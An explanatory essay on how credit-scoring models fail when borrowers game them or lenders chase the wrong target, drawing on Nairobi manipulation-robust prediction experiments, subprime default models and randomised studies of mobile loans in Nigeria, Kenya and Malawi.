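When people learn which numbers raise a credit score, some manipulate the score by changing those numbers without becoming any more likely to repay. A model that was accurate for past customers can become much less accurate once people know that lenders use it to decide who gets a loan. Similarly, if investors buy loans based on a few reported numbers, lenders have less reason to look at anything else.

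The line between manipulation and improvement isn't always clear. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) cites a survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which the hope of a larger digital loan was one of the top five reasons people gave for saving in mobile-money accounts. Someone who builds up savings over a year is probably a safer borrower. But the lender may see the same balance if an applicant borrows cash from a cousin and deposits it the day before applying, which doesn't make them a safer borrower.

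### How far will a borrower go?

Suppose a phone lender finds that customers who make more calls tend to repay, so it awards b points per call, and each point is worth one shilling to the borrower in better terms. A borrower who normally makes x0 calls a week can make x calls instead, at a cost of (c/2)(x − x0)² shillings in money and effort. Small changes are cheap and large ones get steadily more expensive. She chooses x to maximise

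bx − (c/2)(x − x0)².

Another call is worth making as long as b is more than its extra cost, c(x − x0). She stops when the two are equal, which gives

x = x0 + b/c.

Suppose two borrowers face a rule that awards one point per call, so b = 1. Amina normally makes 20 calls, and her cost is low at c = 0.05, perhaps because she has a cheap calling plan. Joseph normally makes 30 calls, and his cost is c = 0.1. Amina adds 20 calls and Joseph adds 10, so both reach 40 and the lender can no longer tell them apart.

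The difference in their costs causes the damage. If both had c = 0.1, each would add ten calls and Joseph would stay ten ahead. The lender could subtract ten from everyone and recover the original scores, but its customers would still have wasted money on calls.

Lowering the reward restores some of the difference. At half a point per call, Amina makes 30 calls and Joseph 35, and he scores 2.5 points more. No other reward per call would give him a larger lead, but 10 points separated them before they knew about the rule. Multiplying everyone's score by four afterwards would not help, because each call would then be worth two points and Amina would overtake him.

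### A model that expects people to respond

Björkegren and colleagues account for this response when they train a model. They first record how people behave when nothing depends on it, which gives x0. They then pay randomly chosen people to change one behaviour at a time. They use the size of the change to estimate how hard the behaviour is to manipulate, c, and the variation in responses to estimate how much people differ in their ability to manipulate it.

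The last step is to choose the weights. If y is the right score for a person, an ordinary linear model chooses a and b to minimise the total of

(y − a − b·x0)²

over everyone in the training data. The robust model minimises the total of

(y − a − b(x0 + b/c))²

instead. It therefore looks for the rule that will predict best after people have responded to that same rule. If the right scores for Amina and Joseph are 20 and 30, the ordinary model awards one point per call and the robust model awards half a point.

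Real models use several behaviours, and the robust method generally moves weight from those that are easy to change to those that are harder. The lender doesn't know how hard each new applicant would find it to change a behaviour, so the method averages the error over many random draws from the range of difficulty found in training. However, the method can increase the weight on an easily manipulated behaviour if the people who manipulate it most easily are also the ones the lender wants, because their extra effort is then useful information.

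### An imitation lender in Nairobi

Björkegren and colleagues tested this on 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, using an app they built to imitate digital credit: small, short-term loans that an algorithm approves and that people receive and repay by phone. Lenders often decide based on how applicants use their phones. The app recorded over 1,000 measures of phone use, from calls and texts to battery level.

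Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending to participants. Instead, the app paid people according to its prediction of a personal characteristic, such as their income or intelligence. The average weekly payment was similar to a typical Kenyan digital loan at the time, about $5.

In the first stage, participants received weekly offers such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. The researchers randomised both the rewarded behaviour and the amount. Their estimates imply that paying one cent per text would lead a typical person to send about 29 more texts a week, while paying one cent per call would lead to about two more outgoing calls or one more incoming call. Someone at the 90th percentile of ability to manipulate these behaviours found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

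In the second stage, for example, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) to people it classified as high earners. The researchers randomly assigned each participant an ordinary or a robust rule, and either hid the rule or disclosed it. Participants who saw the rule got the formula in plain words and a calculator that showed what they would earn.

The ordinary income rule added 0.63 cents for each outgoing call and 0.07 cents for each text received, and subtracted 0.40 cents for each text sent. The robust rule kept most of the reward for calls, at 0.54 cents, but cut the penalty for sending a text to 0.11 cents. It also left out the total number of texts received and used texts sent or received in the evening, which are somewhat harder to manipulate.

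The researchers measured error as the typical gap between what the app paid someone and what it should have paid given the person's true characteristic. Across all the characteristics they tested, the errors were as follows:

| Conditions | Ordinary rules | Robust rules |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for changing behaviour | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Reward offered, rule hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Reward offered, rule disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

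The robust rules give up some accuracy on ordinary behaviour, so, as expected, they did slightly worse when nobody had a reason to manipulate. Once the rules were public, the robust rules had 11% lower error than the ordinary ones, a statistically significant difference. For income alone, the difference was 5% and could easily have been due to chance.

Disclosing the ordinary rules raised their error by 23%. Disclosed robust rules had 9.3% more error than hidden ordinary ones, based on the errors reported in the online appendix to the published *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026). An early draft, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), had put the figure at about 8%. The comparison with hidden ordinary rules is the right one for a lender deciding whether to publish its rule and switch methods at the same time.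 Disclosing the robust rules raised their error by 11%.

### How much does the experiment prove?

The experiment shows that people change their behaviour to suit a published rule and that a model can allow for this. It is weaker evidence about how much a lender would gain from such a model. In the reported regressions, phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income or intelligence, so most of the error in the table did not come from manipulation. Lenders, by contrast, predict repayment, usually from longer records, and their customers may try harder to game the rule or give up sooner.

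The choice of characteristics probably favoured the robust method. After registering their plan, the researchers added a selection criterion that the ordinary and robust rules had to differ enough. They acknowledge that the characteristics they chose may be more sensitive to manipulation than randomly chosen ones.

The researchers also found mistakes in their cost estimates after the experiment had ended. These seem to have mattered little, since the median robust rule they used achieved 90% of the improvement expected from the corrected version. Some participants had already practised the relevant behaviours in the first stage, but leaving them out gave similar results for the disclosed rules.

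The model of manipulation was better at comparing rules than at predicting exact errors. It predicted an error of $7.78 for the disclosed ordinary rules, far above the actual $4.64, but its prediction of $4.02 for the robust rules was close to the actual $4.13. A lender may therefore not need precise cost estimates if it can identify the most vulnerable rules.

Guesses about the costs might even be able to replace measurements. The researchers asked 13 experts and 158 online workers to predict how much Kenyans would change their phone use for money. The guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. But in simulations, an income rule based on the guesses removed about four fifths as much of the extra error as one based on the measured costs. For a rule predicting intelligence, the guesses made no real difference.

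### Manipulation at real lenders

Direct evidence of borrowers manipulating mobile-loan scores is mostly anecdotal. Björkegren and colleagues quote a 2015 Bloomberg story about a fraudster who studied a phone lender's approvals for several months, using 30 SIM cards to create different sets of data. Once he had worked out the algorithm, he took $30,000 in a day and disappeared. The story shows that a determined person can learn a secret rule by testing it, but not how many ordinary borrowers do the same. The 2020 draft mentions that over 50,000 websites contained the phrase "hack your credit score", which shows demand for such advice without establishing that it works.

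The evidence about lenders' own staff is better. *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020) studied almost a quarter of a million retail loan applications. The lender calculated its ratings only from hard information, meaning facts that someone can record and, at least in principle, check. Loan officers whose pay depended on the volume of loans still manipulated the ratings significantly.

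In an earlier version of the study, Berg, Puri and Rocholl report that loan officers made repeated attempts to get applications over the cut-off, and that loans that took more attempts were more likely to default. Repeated attempts would weaken a cut-off even if every entry were an honest estimate. An unsuitable applicant with a 20% chance of passing on any one attempt has a 49% chance of passing at least once in three independent attempts.

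The faulty target here was in the staff's pay, as it was at the British lender whose examiners earned bonuses for avoiding early defaults. An officer paid by volume gains as much from a bad loan as from a good one, and would still have a reason to feed false information to a more accurate rating model. Similarly, Indian officials misreported the crop yields used in a formula that would have worked with accurate data.

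### Lending to the numbers that investors see

The largest documented case involved American subprime mortgages, home loans to people with weak credit records. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) examines subprime loans that lenders made between 1997 and 2006 and sold to investors. Over that period, the share of new subprime loans sold this way rose from about 30% to almost 85%.

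Investors saw a borrower's credit score and the loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a percentage of the home's value). They didn't see what a loan officer might learn in an interview, for example that the borrower was about to lose her job or that the appraiser had exaggerated the home's value. Rajan and colleagues call this soft information because an outsider can't verify it.

Selling loans discourages a lender from collecting soft information. As a simplified example, suppose an interview costs $400, and one applicant in 20 has a hidden problem that would lead to a loss of $40,000. If the lender keeps every loan, interviewing saves it an average of $2,000 per applicant. If it sells 85% of its loans at prices based only on the reported numbers, it bears 15% of the losses, so interviewing saves it an average of $300, which is less than the interview costs.

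Interest rates changed as this account predicts. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios together explained about 3% of the variation in subprime interest rates in 1997 and almost 50% by 2006. The spread of rates among borrowers with the same credit score also shrank, by about 6.8% a year for scores below 600, where soft information should matter most, and by about 2.5% a year for higher scores.

As lenders relied more on credit scores, models that used the scores became worse at predicting default. That should not have happened if lenders relied on the scores more simply because the scores had become more informative. Rajan and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a standard statistical model rather than machine learning, to loans from 1997 to 2000 and used it to predict how many later loans would default within two years. For loans made in 2004, it predicted that about 6% would default,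 and 13.9% did. For loans made in 2006, the prediction was too low by 25.5 percentage points.

The errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores and high loan-to-value ratios. From 2003 they were also larger for loans with little documentation of the borrower's income and assets, which fits the theory, since soft information matters more when there is less paperwork. As a check, the researchers fitted the same kind of model to low-documentation loans from the late 1990s and predicted defaults on those made in 1999 and 2000, when lenders did not yet sell most of their loans. The average error was close to zero.

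*The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015), the version published six years later, adds that the interest rate itself became a worse predictor of default. A lender that sets rates using everything it knows reveals some of its private information through those rates. If it uses only the reported numbers, investors learn little new from the rate.

This could happen without lenders falsifying anything. A borrower with an accurate score could still be riskier than someone with the same score five years earlier, because lenders had stopped turning away people with problems that the score missed.

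Investors wanted to know how many borrowers would default, and a perfect forecast would have warned them, so for them this was a prediction error. The arrangement worked for lenders as long as investors kept buying, so the main problem between the two was a conflict of interest.

### Was it the house prices?

Falling house prices are the obvious rival explanation. A borrower in difficulty can sell the house or refinance while prices are rising, but may have to default when they fall. A model fitted to data from the late 1990s would have captured little of this effect.

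Falling national house prices cannot fully explain why the model underpredicted defaults. It also underpredicted them for loans made in 2004 or before, which did not go through a national fall in their first two years. The national house-price index did not fall below its level of two years earlier until August 2007.

For later loans, Rajan and colleagues ran a stricter test. They refitted the model each year on all earlier loans and also gave it the actual change in each state's house prices over the two years after each loan. No lender could have known this at the time. The average errors, in percentage points, were as follows:

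| Year of loan | Model fitted to 1997–2000 | Refitted on all earlier loans | Refitted, with future house prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14.7 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| 2006 | 25.5 | 15.1 | 6.1 |

House prices therefore accounted for a large part of the remaining error, but left 59% of it unexplained for 2005 and 40% for 2006.

The half of the error that remains after adding house prices doesn't measure how much harm lenders did by ignoring soft information, because statewide averages hide towns where prices collapsed. The model's estimate of how prices affect default also came mainly from years when prices were rising, and the effect of a fall may be much stronger. On the other hand, adding house prices made little difference for loans made between 2001 and 2004, so house prices can't explain the earlier errors.

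Rajan and colleagues also considered whether borrowers had inflated their credit scores. A temporary improvement should disappear soon after the loan, so they checked a second set of loans for scores that fell within a year. Such falls were more common among people with high scores, but the default model had made its worst errors for people with low scores, so manipulation by borrowers is unlikely to be the main cause of those errors. The researchers also cite a study by Keys and colleagues, which found more defaults among loans that were more likely to be sold than among others with similar risk characteristics. This is more direct evidence against the lenders because it compares similar loans instead of different years.

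Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, question how much the sale of loans explains why models predict defaults badly. They used records of millions of American mortgages made between 2004 and 2016, including prime loans and loans that lenders kept. Both logistic regression and machine learning models often predicted defaults badly for loans made outside the years they were trained on. Their predictions were still poor after 2008, when the market for privately packaged mortgages had almost disappeared.

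A later study attributes the failure of default models to changes in the economy and in what borrowers expect from it. For example, a small down payment may mean one thing when buyers correctly expect prices to rise and another when those expectations are wrong. This shows that default models can fail without any change in how lenders screen applicants. But it doesn't explain why the errors in the earlier study were concentrated where soft information mattered most, so both explanations are probably partly right.

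### Does retraining help?

Lenders usually deal with changing behaviour by retraining their models on newer data. Retraining cut the error on the subprime loans by about 40% in both years, but the retrained model still missed a large share of defaults.

Even that result overstates the benefit of retraining. The model for 2006 loans was trained on the two-year outcomes of loans made in 2005, which nobody knew in full until the end of 2007. The rating agency Standard & Poor's raised its predicted defaults for loans without documentation by about 60%, but only in November 2007. Digital lenders have an advantage because they find out within weeks whether a customer has repaid.

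Fast retraining can still go wrong if people respond to each new rule. In the following example, every new rule fits the latest data perfectly but fails as soon as the lender uses it. Under the robust rule of half a point per call, Amina makes 30 calls and Joseph makes 35. An analyst who knows that their right scores are 20 and 30 sees that Joseph's five extra calls go with ten extra points, and raises the reward to two points per call. Amina now makes 60 calls and Joseph makes 50, so Amina ranks first despite being the weaker customer. In the new data, more calls go with a lower score, so the analyst subtracts a point per call. Amina then stops calling and Joseph makes 20 calls. Fitting the rule to the latest data gives half a point per call again, and the cycle restarts.

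Björkegren and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with 10,000 people and three behaviours, one of which was the best predictor but also the easiest to manipulate:

| Rule | Weight on the easiest behaviour | Squared error in training data | Squared error after people respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.01 | 0.25 | 4,198 |
| Retrained once | −0.02 | 1.90 | 1,491 |
| Retrained twice | 3.01 | 0.25 | 4,215 |
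| Retrained 1,000 times | 3.54 | 0.32 | 8,401 |
| Robust | 0.29 | 7.27 | 6.86 |

The ordinary model's developers would have found its training error reassuring every time. The researchers chose these settings to show how much damage manipulation can do, so the size of the errors is not evidence about real lenders. Training on all past data instead of only the latest round made the swings smaller, but the retrained rule still did worse than the robust one.

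Simulations based on the costs measured in Nairobi gave less dramatic results. Retraining performed almost as well as the robust method after about four rounds, then got worse. The income rule declined only slightly, but the intelligence rule eventually performed worse than it had before any retraining.

More varied training data can help when economic change, rather than manipulation, makes a credit model less reliable. Kiefer and Mayock found that using loans from a mix of good and bad years generally made logistic regression more stable, but had little effect on a random forest, a more flexible method that combines many decision trees.

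People can change most behaviours with some effort or expense, and some of the easiest to change, such as a phone's average battery level, are among the most predictive. Some lenders may still prefer to leave out any behaviour that is easy to manipulate. In the Nairobi simulations, excluding the behaviours that were easiest to change discarded useful information, and the robust method did better by keeping them but giving them less weight.

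A robust rule works only if the lender sticks to it. The rule gives borrowers less reason to manipulate their data, so the data look more trustworthy and the lender is tempted to rely on them more. Frankel and Kartik analyse this commitment problem in *Improving Information*. A government or a search engine may be able to commit to a rule that puts less weight on the data than the data seem to justify. That is harder in a competitive market such as lending, because a rival that gives the data full weight will pick better customers in the short run. Once enough lenders do this, borrowers again have more reason to manipulate their data.

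### Does secrecy help?

Keeping the rule secret worked well in Nairobi, at least for a week at a time. When the app offered a reward but hid the rule, the ordinary rules' error was only 3% higher than with no reward. Participants tried to guess how high earners use their phones and often guessed wrong. About 61% of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the opposite direction to what the rule rewarded, compared with about a quarter when people could see the rule.

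But the experiment gave participants little chance to learn. Nobody who had seen the rule for a characteristic later got a challenge on that characteristic with the rule hidden. Real borrowers can apply many times, watch their limits change and share what they learn with friends. The fraudster with 30 SIM cards needed a few months to learn a rule that the lender thought was secret. A secret rule can therefore look reliable and then suddenly fail once someone works it out.

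Uncertainty may also discourage risk-averse people from manipulating their scores, since they would be paying for calls or deposits that might not help. But an honest borrower who doesn't know that missed payments on an old phone contract are lowering her score can't correct the record or pay off the debt. European data-protection law gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions, which limits how much a lender can hide.

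## Does a mobile loan that is repaid help the borrower?

A borrower can repay a mobile loan in full and still be worse off for having taken it. The lender sees the repayment but not what the borrower gave up to make it. Studies in Nigeria, Kenya and Malawi suggest that small mobile loans help new borrowers a little on average, at least at first, but the studies provide much less evidence about which borrowers end up worse off.

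### From phone records to a credit limit

Many Africans have no credit history with a bank, so digital lenders score their phone and mobile-money records instead. M-Shwari, one of the best-known products, was launched in Kenya in 2012 by the Commercial Bank of Africa and the phone company Safaricom. According to *Fintech and Household Resilience to Shocks* (Bharadwaj, Jack and Suri, 2019), customers must have used Safaricom's mobile-money service, M-PESA, for at least six months. The bank scores them when they open an account and tells them their credit limit but not their score. A first loan can be as small as 100 shillings (about $1). The limit rises when they repay on time, and people who start with a limit of zero can qualify later by saving. *Open Platforms for Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (2019) reports that machine-learning classifiers help decide who gets such loans.

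Lenders that work through smartphone apps can collect more data. Chen, Even-Tov and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Lending and Financial Well-Being*, studied one in Kenya that asks applicants for access to their phone data and uses machine learning to turn it into a score. Brailovskaya, Dupas and Robinson (2021), in *Is Digital Credit Filling a Hole or Digging a Hole?*, report that Kutchova, a loan offered on Airtel's phone network in Malawi, bases its score on each customer's "predicted profitability" rather than on predicted default.

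These loans have no collateral, so the main penalty for default is losing access to further loans. M-Shwari also extends an overdue loan for 30 days, charges another 7.5% fee, and reports the borrower to a credit bureau after 120 days. Once a Kutchova loan is late, the lender tries to take the money from the borrower's mobile-money account. Chen and colleagues mention the harsher practice of telling a borrower's friends and family about the debt, which their lender does not do.

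### What a repaid loan can hide

Suppose Faith, Mercy and Esther each borrow 1,000 shillings for a month at a 7.5% fee, and each repays 1,075 shillings on time. Faith bought vegetables with the money and sold them for 1,400. Mercy cut her family's meals because she feared losing access to credit. Esther borrowed the 1,075 shillings from another app. The lender labels all three loans "repaid" and may raise each woman's limit.

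If Esther keeps repaying each loan with a new one on the same terms, she will owe about 2,380 shillings after a year and have eleven repaid loans on her record. The rising limits make this possible. A lender that sees only its own share of those loans could mistake her for one of its best customers.

Default doesn't prove harm either. Someone who spends a $5 loan on medicine and never repays it may lose only the chance to borrow again. Repayment records can't show whether a loan helped, because they don't compare the borrower's life with what it would have been without the loan.

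Default can also look rarer when it is measured per loan rather than per borrower. At the Nigerian lender discussed below, 7% of loans ended in default, but 23% of borrowers defaulted at least once within about three months. If each loan has a 7% chance of default, someone who takes up to four has a 25% chance of defaulting on one of them.

### Profit and financial inclusion

If a lender wants only profit, Mercy's missed meals reflect a conflict of interest between her and the lender, not a specification failure. The last two sections showed that default can be a poor proxy even for profit, but fixing the proxy would not necessarily help Mercy.

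Kutchova shows how far the two interests can diverge. Brailovskaya and colleagues report how its loans ended:

| Outcome | Share of loans | Average repaid, as a share of the loan |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid in full, on time | 38% | 110% |
| Repaid in full, but late | 47% | 127% |
| Partly repaid | 4% | 38% |
| Nothing repaid | 11% | 0% |

If everyone who repaid late had paid on time, the lender would have recovered only about 95% of the money it lent. Its profit therefore depended on late fees. The published terms listed a late fee of 2.5%, but the lender charged 12.5%, and most borrowers could not have known this before taking their first loan. Borrowers with higher scores paid somewhat more in late fees, which fits a score that predicts profitability better than one meant to find people who can easily afford a loan.

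Other lenders also say they serve financial inclusion, which means giving poor people access to useful financial services. If they do aim for this, a score that predicts only repayment leaves out part of their aim, and harm to borrowers can be a specification failure. The conditions attached to a development bank's funding would be better evidence of that aim than an advertising slogan. The number of people with a loan is also only a proxy for inclusion, since Esther counts as a success by that measure.

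### Automatic approval in Nigeria

The first randomised trial of digital credit's effect on borrowers took place at a Nigerian lender that scores applicants from their smartphone data. *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2022) reports that the lender enrolled 46,937 new applicants between August 2019 and February 2020. It approved half of them whatever their credit score, unless it suspected fraud. The other half had to reach the usual cut-off score. The loans usually lasted 28 days and cost 15 to 22% a month, and first loans averaged about $15.

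The researchers surveyed applicants by phone about three months after they applied and analysed 1,618 responses. Among applicants who scored below the cut-off, automatic approval raised borrowing from the lender by about $30 and improved subjective well-being by 0.28 standard deviations. Most of the improvement came from fewer symptoms of depression. The researchers found no significant effect on income, spending, savings, the ability to cope with emergencies or women's economic power. Randomly offering people larger first loans made no significant difference to their well-being.

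Borrowers showed little sign of borrowing elsewhere to repay. Automatic approval did not increase the use of other digital lenders, and it reduced informal borrowing, mainly from friends and family.

The gain in well-being is surprisingly large. Cash transfers involve far more money and don't have to be repaid, yet Björkegren and colleagues cite an average gain in mental health from them of only about 0.11 standard deviations. However, their own estimate for loans has a 95% range of roughly 0.07 to 0.49, so the true effect could be much smaller. Timing may also have increased the measured gain. Borrowers had not yet repaid 46% of the credit they had received, so some had benefited from the money before having to repay it.

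The survey covered only about 3.5% of the people in the trial. The researchers also excluded respondents who had never received a credit score, usually because they hadn't opened the app or their data had failed to upload. This removed 31% of respondents in the automatic group but only 13% in the standard group. Random assignment should have made those shares similar, so the remaining groups may differ in unrecorded ways, although their recorded characteristics were well balanced.

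### Just above and below the cut-off

Studies of M-Shwari and Kutchova used the lenders' credit-score cut-offs instead of a trial. Kutchova customers in Malawi needed a score of 834 to borrow. People who scored 833 were probably much like those who scored 834, so a sudden difference in how the two groups fared later is likely to come from access to loans. This method, called regression discontinuity, estimates the effect only for people near the cut-off.

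Bharadwaj and colleagues sampled 6,000 M-Shwari customers within about ten points of the cut-off and surveyed them nearly two years after they opened their accounts. About 68% of households without access to loans gave up spending after a setback such as illness or a lost job. Access made households 6.3 percentage points less likely to do so. The 95% confidence interval is wide, roughly 0.4 to 12 points. Access had no significant effect on savings or assets, and M-Shwari loans did not replace other kinds of credit.

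In Malawi, Brailovskaya and colleagues analysed survey answers from 3,996 people. Access to mobile loans raised the share who were satisfied with their finances by 12 percentage points, from 55%, but had no significant effect on food security, savings or total debt. The gain in satisfaction is suspiciously large, because people with access had borrowed only about $2 more on average. It may be due to chance, since the study tested several outcomes.

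The researchers also ran a randomised trial of financial education with 26,467 customers. One group could take a 15-minute lesson by automated phone call that explained the fees and suggested alternatives such as savings. The share who took a loan in the next three months rose by 4 percentage points, from about 25%, although the researchers had expected the lesson to reduce borrowing. Each new loan was slightly more likely to be repaid on time, so a lender that tracked only repayment per loan would have seen an improvement. But because new customers took more loans, the share of them in default after nine months rose by 1.7 percentage points, from about 15%.

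The lesson also gave the wrong late fee, because the researchers relied on the published 2.5% and found the real fee only when they analysed the loan records. Two thirds of the people who took the lesson said it made Kutchova seem cheaper than they had thought. Brailovskaya and colleagues doubt that the error explains the extra borrowing, since most customers hadn't known there was a late fee. Still, a lesson that gave the true fee might have discouraged more people from borrowing.

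### Random approvals in Kenya

The most favourable results come from the Kenyan lender that Chen and colleagues studied. From April 2018 it approved a small random share of the applicants its model had rejected, much as Monedo did in Spain. The researchers compared 5,023 of these borrowers with similar applicants who had stayed rejected. After an average of about five months and 4.5 loans, the borrowers reported monthly incomes 21% higher than the comparison group's and were more likely to have work. According to phone data, they also made larger money transfers and travelled to 9% more cities.

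These gains are probably too high. The researchers could measure a change only for people who applied again, and the lender didn't let defaulters reapply. Suppose, for example, that loans have no effect on anyone. Over five months, 80 of every 100 people see their income rise by 10% and 20 see it fall by 40%, so the average change is zero. If the 20 borrowers whose income fell default and drop out of the data, the remaining borrowers show an average gain of 10%. Rejected applicants had no loan to default on, so those whose income fell could still reapply and stay in the comparison.

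To address this problem, Chen and colleagues repeated part of the analysis with data that the app collected whether or not people reapplied. The gains in transfers and travel remained over an average of about eight months. But people could still delete the app, and this check could not cover income or employment.

Travel and text messages are also only proxies for well-being. Richer people tend to travel more, but a borrower might also go from town to town looking for money to repay a loan.

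### Complaints about debt and collection

Reports from borrowers are much more negative than the results of these studies. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reports that widespread consumer complaints led Kenya's parliament to put digital lenders under the central bank's supervision. Critics whom Björkegren and colleagues cite accuse lenders of using opaque terms and predatory practices and of trapping people in debt. In Malawi, almost half of Kutchova's borrowers paid late fees at least twice. Those who paid the most tended to be younger, better educated and more active users of mobile money, and they were not the poorest.

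Complaints can show that abuse happens but not how common it is, because satisfied borrowers rarely complain. A trial's average, meanwhile, can hide serious harm to a few borrowers. If a loan improved well-being by 0.35 standard deviations for 95% of borrowers and reduced it by a full standard deviation for the other 5%, the average would still be a gain of 0.28, the same as in Nigeria.

Researchers also depend on lenders who agree to share their data. The Nigerian lender charged no late fees, and the Kenyan one said it did not shame borrowers, so their results don't show that lenders who charge late fees or shame borrowers are harmless. The studies also mostly cover small loans to people a lender had rejected or only just accepted. The claim that digital credit usually harms these people looks weak, but the studies provide little evidence either way about people who have borrowed for years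 or owe money to several apps at once.

### A credit score that includes welfare

A lender that cares about its borrowers could include their welfare in the score. *Credit Scores That Prioritize Customer Welfare* (2023) tests this idea on the data from the Nigerian trial. A machine-learning method called a generalised random forest makes two predictions for each applicant: P, the profit from lending to them, and W, the change in their subjective well-being if they get a loan. The lender approves the applicant if

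(1 − α)P + αW ≥ 0,

where α is the weight on welfare, from 0 for a lender that cares only about profit to 1 for one that cares only about welfare.

Suppose three people apply, with profit and welfare each measured in standard units. Ngozi has a predicted profit of 0.3 and a welfare effect of −0.5. Musa's figures are −0.1 and 1.0, and Emeka's are −1.0 and 0.5. Raising α changes who gets a loan:

| Weight on welfare (α) | Approved | Total profit | Total welfare |
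|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ngozi | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| 0.1 | Ngozi and Musa | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | Musa | −0.1 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | Musa and Emeka | −1.1 | 1.5 |

The rows trace the trade-off between profit and welfare, and each is the best available compromise for its weight. The first step costs the lender little and helps Musa a lot. The last step is expensive for the lender because Emeka will probably default.

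The Nigerian data produced a similar pattern. Giving up 0.1% of profit raised average welfare by an estimated 11%, and giving up 1% raised it by about 61%. Moving from a weight of 0.1 to equal weights cut profit by 27%.

The 11% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because average predicted welfare was negative when the lender considered only profit, and percentage gains mean little when the starting point is near or below zero. The trial also could not show how loans affect people above the cut-off, because almost all of them could borrow whichever group they were in. Their low welfare estimates therefore don't show that loans fail to help them. There is stronger evidence that some applicants just below the cut-off would gain from a loan at little cost to the lender.

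The score is also limited by its welfare measure, which covers mood and life satisfaction after three months. A lender that gave this measure a large weight might favour people who feel relieved at first but struggle later.

### How precisely can a lender predict who will benefit?

Nobody can observe the same person both with and without a loan, so a prediction of individual benefit is an average for similar people. In the Nigerian study, similar people were those with similar credit scores, because the model used no other information about applicants. Two people with the same score got the same predicted benefit even if one wanted to buy stock for a shop and the other wanted to repay another lender.

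Adding more information would make the people in each group more alike, but it would also make the groups smaller. The standard error of the overall effect on people below the cut-off was 0.106. If the researchers divided these people into ten equal groups, each group's standard error would be about 0.34, and an estimated gain of 0.28 would have a 95% range of roughly −0.4 to 0.9. Estimating each group's effect as precisely as the original average would take about ten times as many people. In Björkegren and colleagues' own comparison, unemployed applicants seemed to gain 0.17 more than others, but the 95% range ran from −0.27 to 0.60.

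Even effects on a lender's own income are hard to estimate for individual borrowers. *Enabling Decision-Making with the Modified Causal Forest* (2024) analyses an experiment in which a South African lender offered clients randomly chosen interest rates. Charging a medium rate instead of a low one changed the lender's returns by an average of 78 rand per client, but the typical standard error of the estimate for an individual client was 506 rand. Lenders record returns automatically, but measuring borrowers' welfare requires surveys, which are expensive and which many borrowers ignore.

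A lender could therefore use these methods to choose a better cut-off or find broad groups that benefit, but it could not reliably tell Faith from Mercy.

### Profit and access at three lenders

Better profit forecasts can lead a lender to reach fewer poor people. Athey, Fava and colleagues (2026), in *Profits and Social Impacts*, studied three microcredit lenders, in South Africa, the Philippines and Bosnia, that had approved some applicants at random. They estimate that using machine learning to choose borrowers could have raised the average profit margin on loans by 7 to 9 percentage points for two of them. But this would have excluded more women and more people from poorer households.

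If a lender also wants to serve these groups, a more accurate profit model would work against that goal. But the conflict is only partial. When Athey and colleagues kept the mix of borrowers' incomes roughly the same and used the model only to choose among people with similar incomes, about half of the extra profit remained.

The estimated effect on household income was too imprecise to determine whether the borrowers chosen for profit would have benefited more or less from their loans. The study therefore shows a trade-off between profit and access to credit, but not between profit and benefit to borrowers.

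### Rules in Kenya and Nigeria

Kenya's central bank has licensed digital lenders since March 2022. Its 2022 regulations forbid lenders to threaten borrowers or to contact people in a borrower's phone address book to collect a debt. By October 2026 it had licensed 281 lenders, according to Capital FM's *CBK licenses 29 more digital lenders, taking total to 281* (2026). Kipkemoi's *CBK licenses 25 more digital lenders* (2026) reports that reviews of applications focus on business models, consumer protection and whether owners and managers are suitable. More than 800 companies had applied by July.

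The market has grown quickly under these rules. Capital FM's *CBK* (2026) reports that the loans held by licensed lenders nearly doubled in 2025, to 110.1 billion shillings. Kipkemoi puts their lending at 8.37 million loans worth 150.56 billion shillings as of May 2026, an average of about 18,000 shillings. The average M-Shwari loan in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study was 480 shillings. The two averages aren't directly comparable because the newer total includes business loans and asset finance. Still, findings about loans of a few dollars may not apply to much larger ones.

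In October 2026 the central bank published new regulations for lenders that don't take deposits. Business Daily's *Thugge raises compliance fees for non-deposit-taking credit firms* reports steep increases in compliance fees and a fine of 1 million shillings for paying the annual fee late. Higher fees may drive out careless operators, but they are hardest on small lenders, who may pass the cost on to borrowers.

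Nigeria regulates these lenders mainly through its consumer-protection agency, the FCCPC. The agency's 2025 regulations require digital lenders to register and allow fines of up to 100 million naira or 1% of turnover.

Rules on disclosure and collection address the clearest abuses, such as Kutchova's hidden late fee, and regulators can enforce them without predicting anyone's welfare. But these rules don't show whether borrowers benefit. *Credit Scores That Prioritize Customer Welfare* suggests that regulators could ask lenders to disclose predicted welfare effects, but those predictions are imprecise. Regulators would learn more by having large lenders approve a small random share of rejected applicants and paying an independent group to survey them a year or more later, including those who default.

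## How could a wrong target be found before it does harm?

Operators can find a wrong target early by checking it against other evidence of the outcome they care about. An ordinary accuracy test doesn't do this, because it compares a model's predictions with the same label developers trained it to predict.

A bad target can sometimes be spotted in a proposal, before the system is used. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes a proposal to allocate donor kidneys by predicting how long each patient would live after a transplant. Patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have been more likely to get one, which would have given people with kidney disease a reason to neglect their health. This incentive, which no accuracy test would have revealed, was one reason the proposal failed.

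### Does the label measure the aim?

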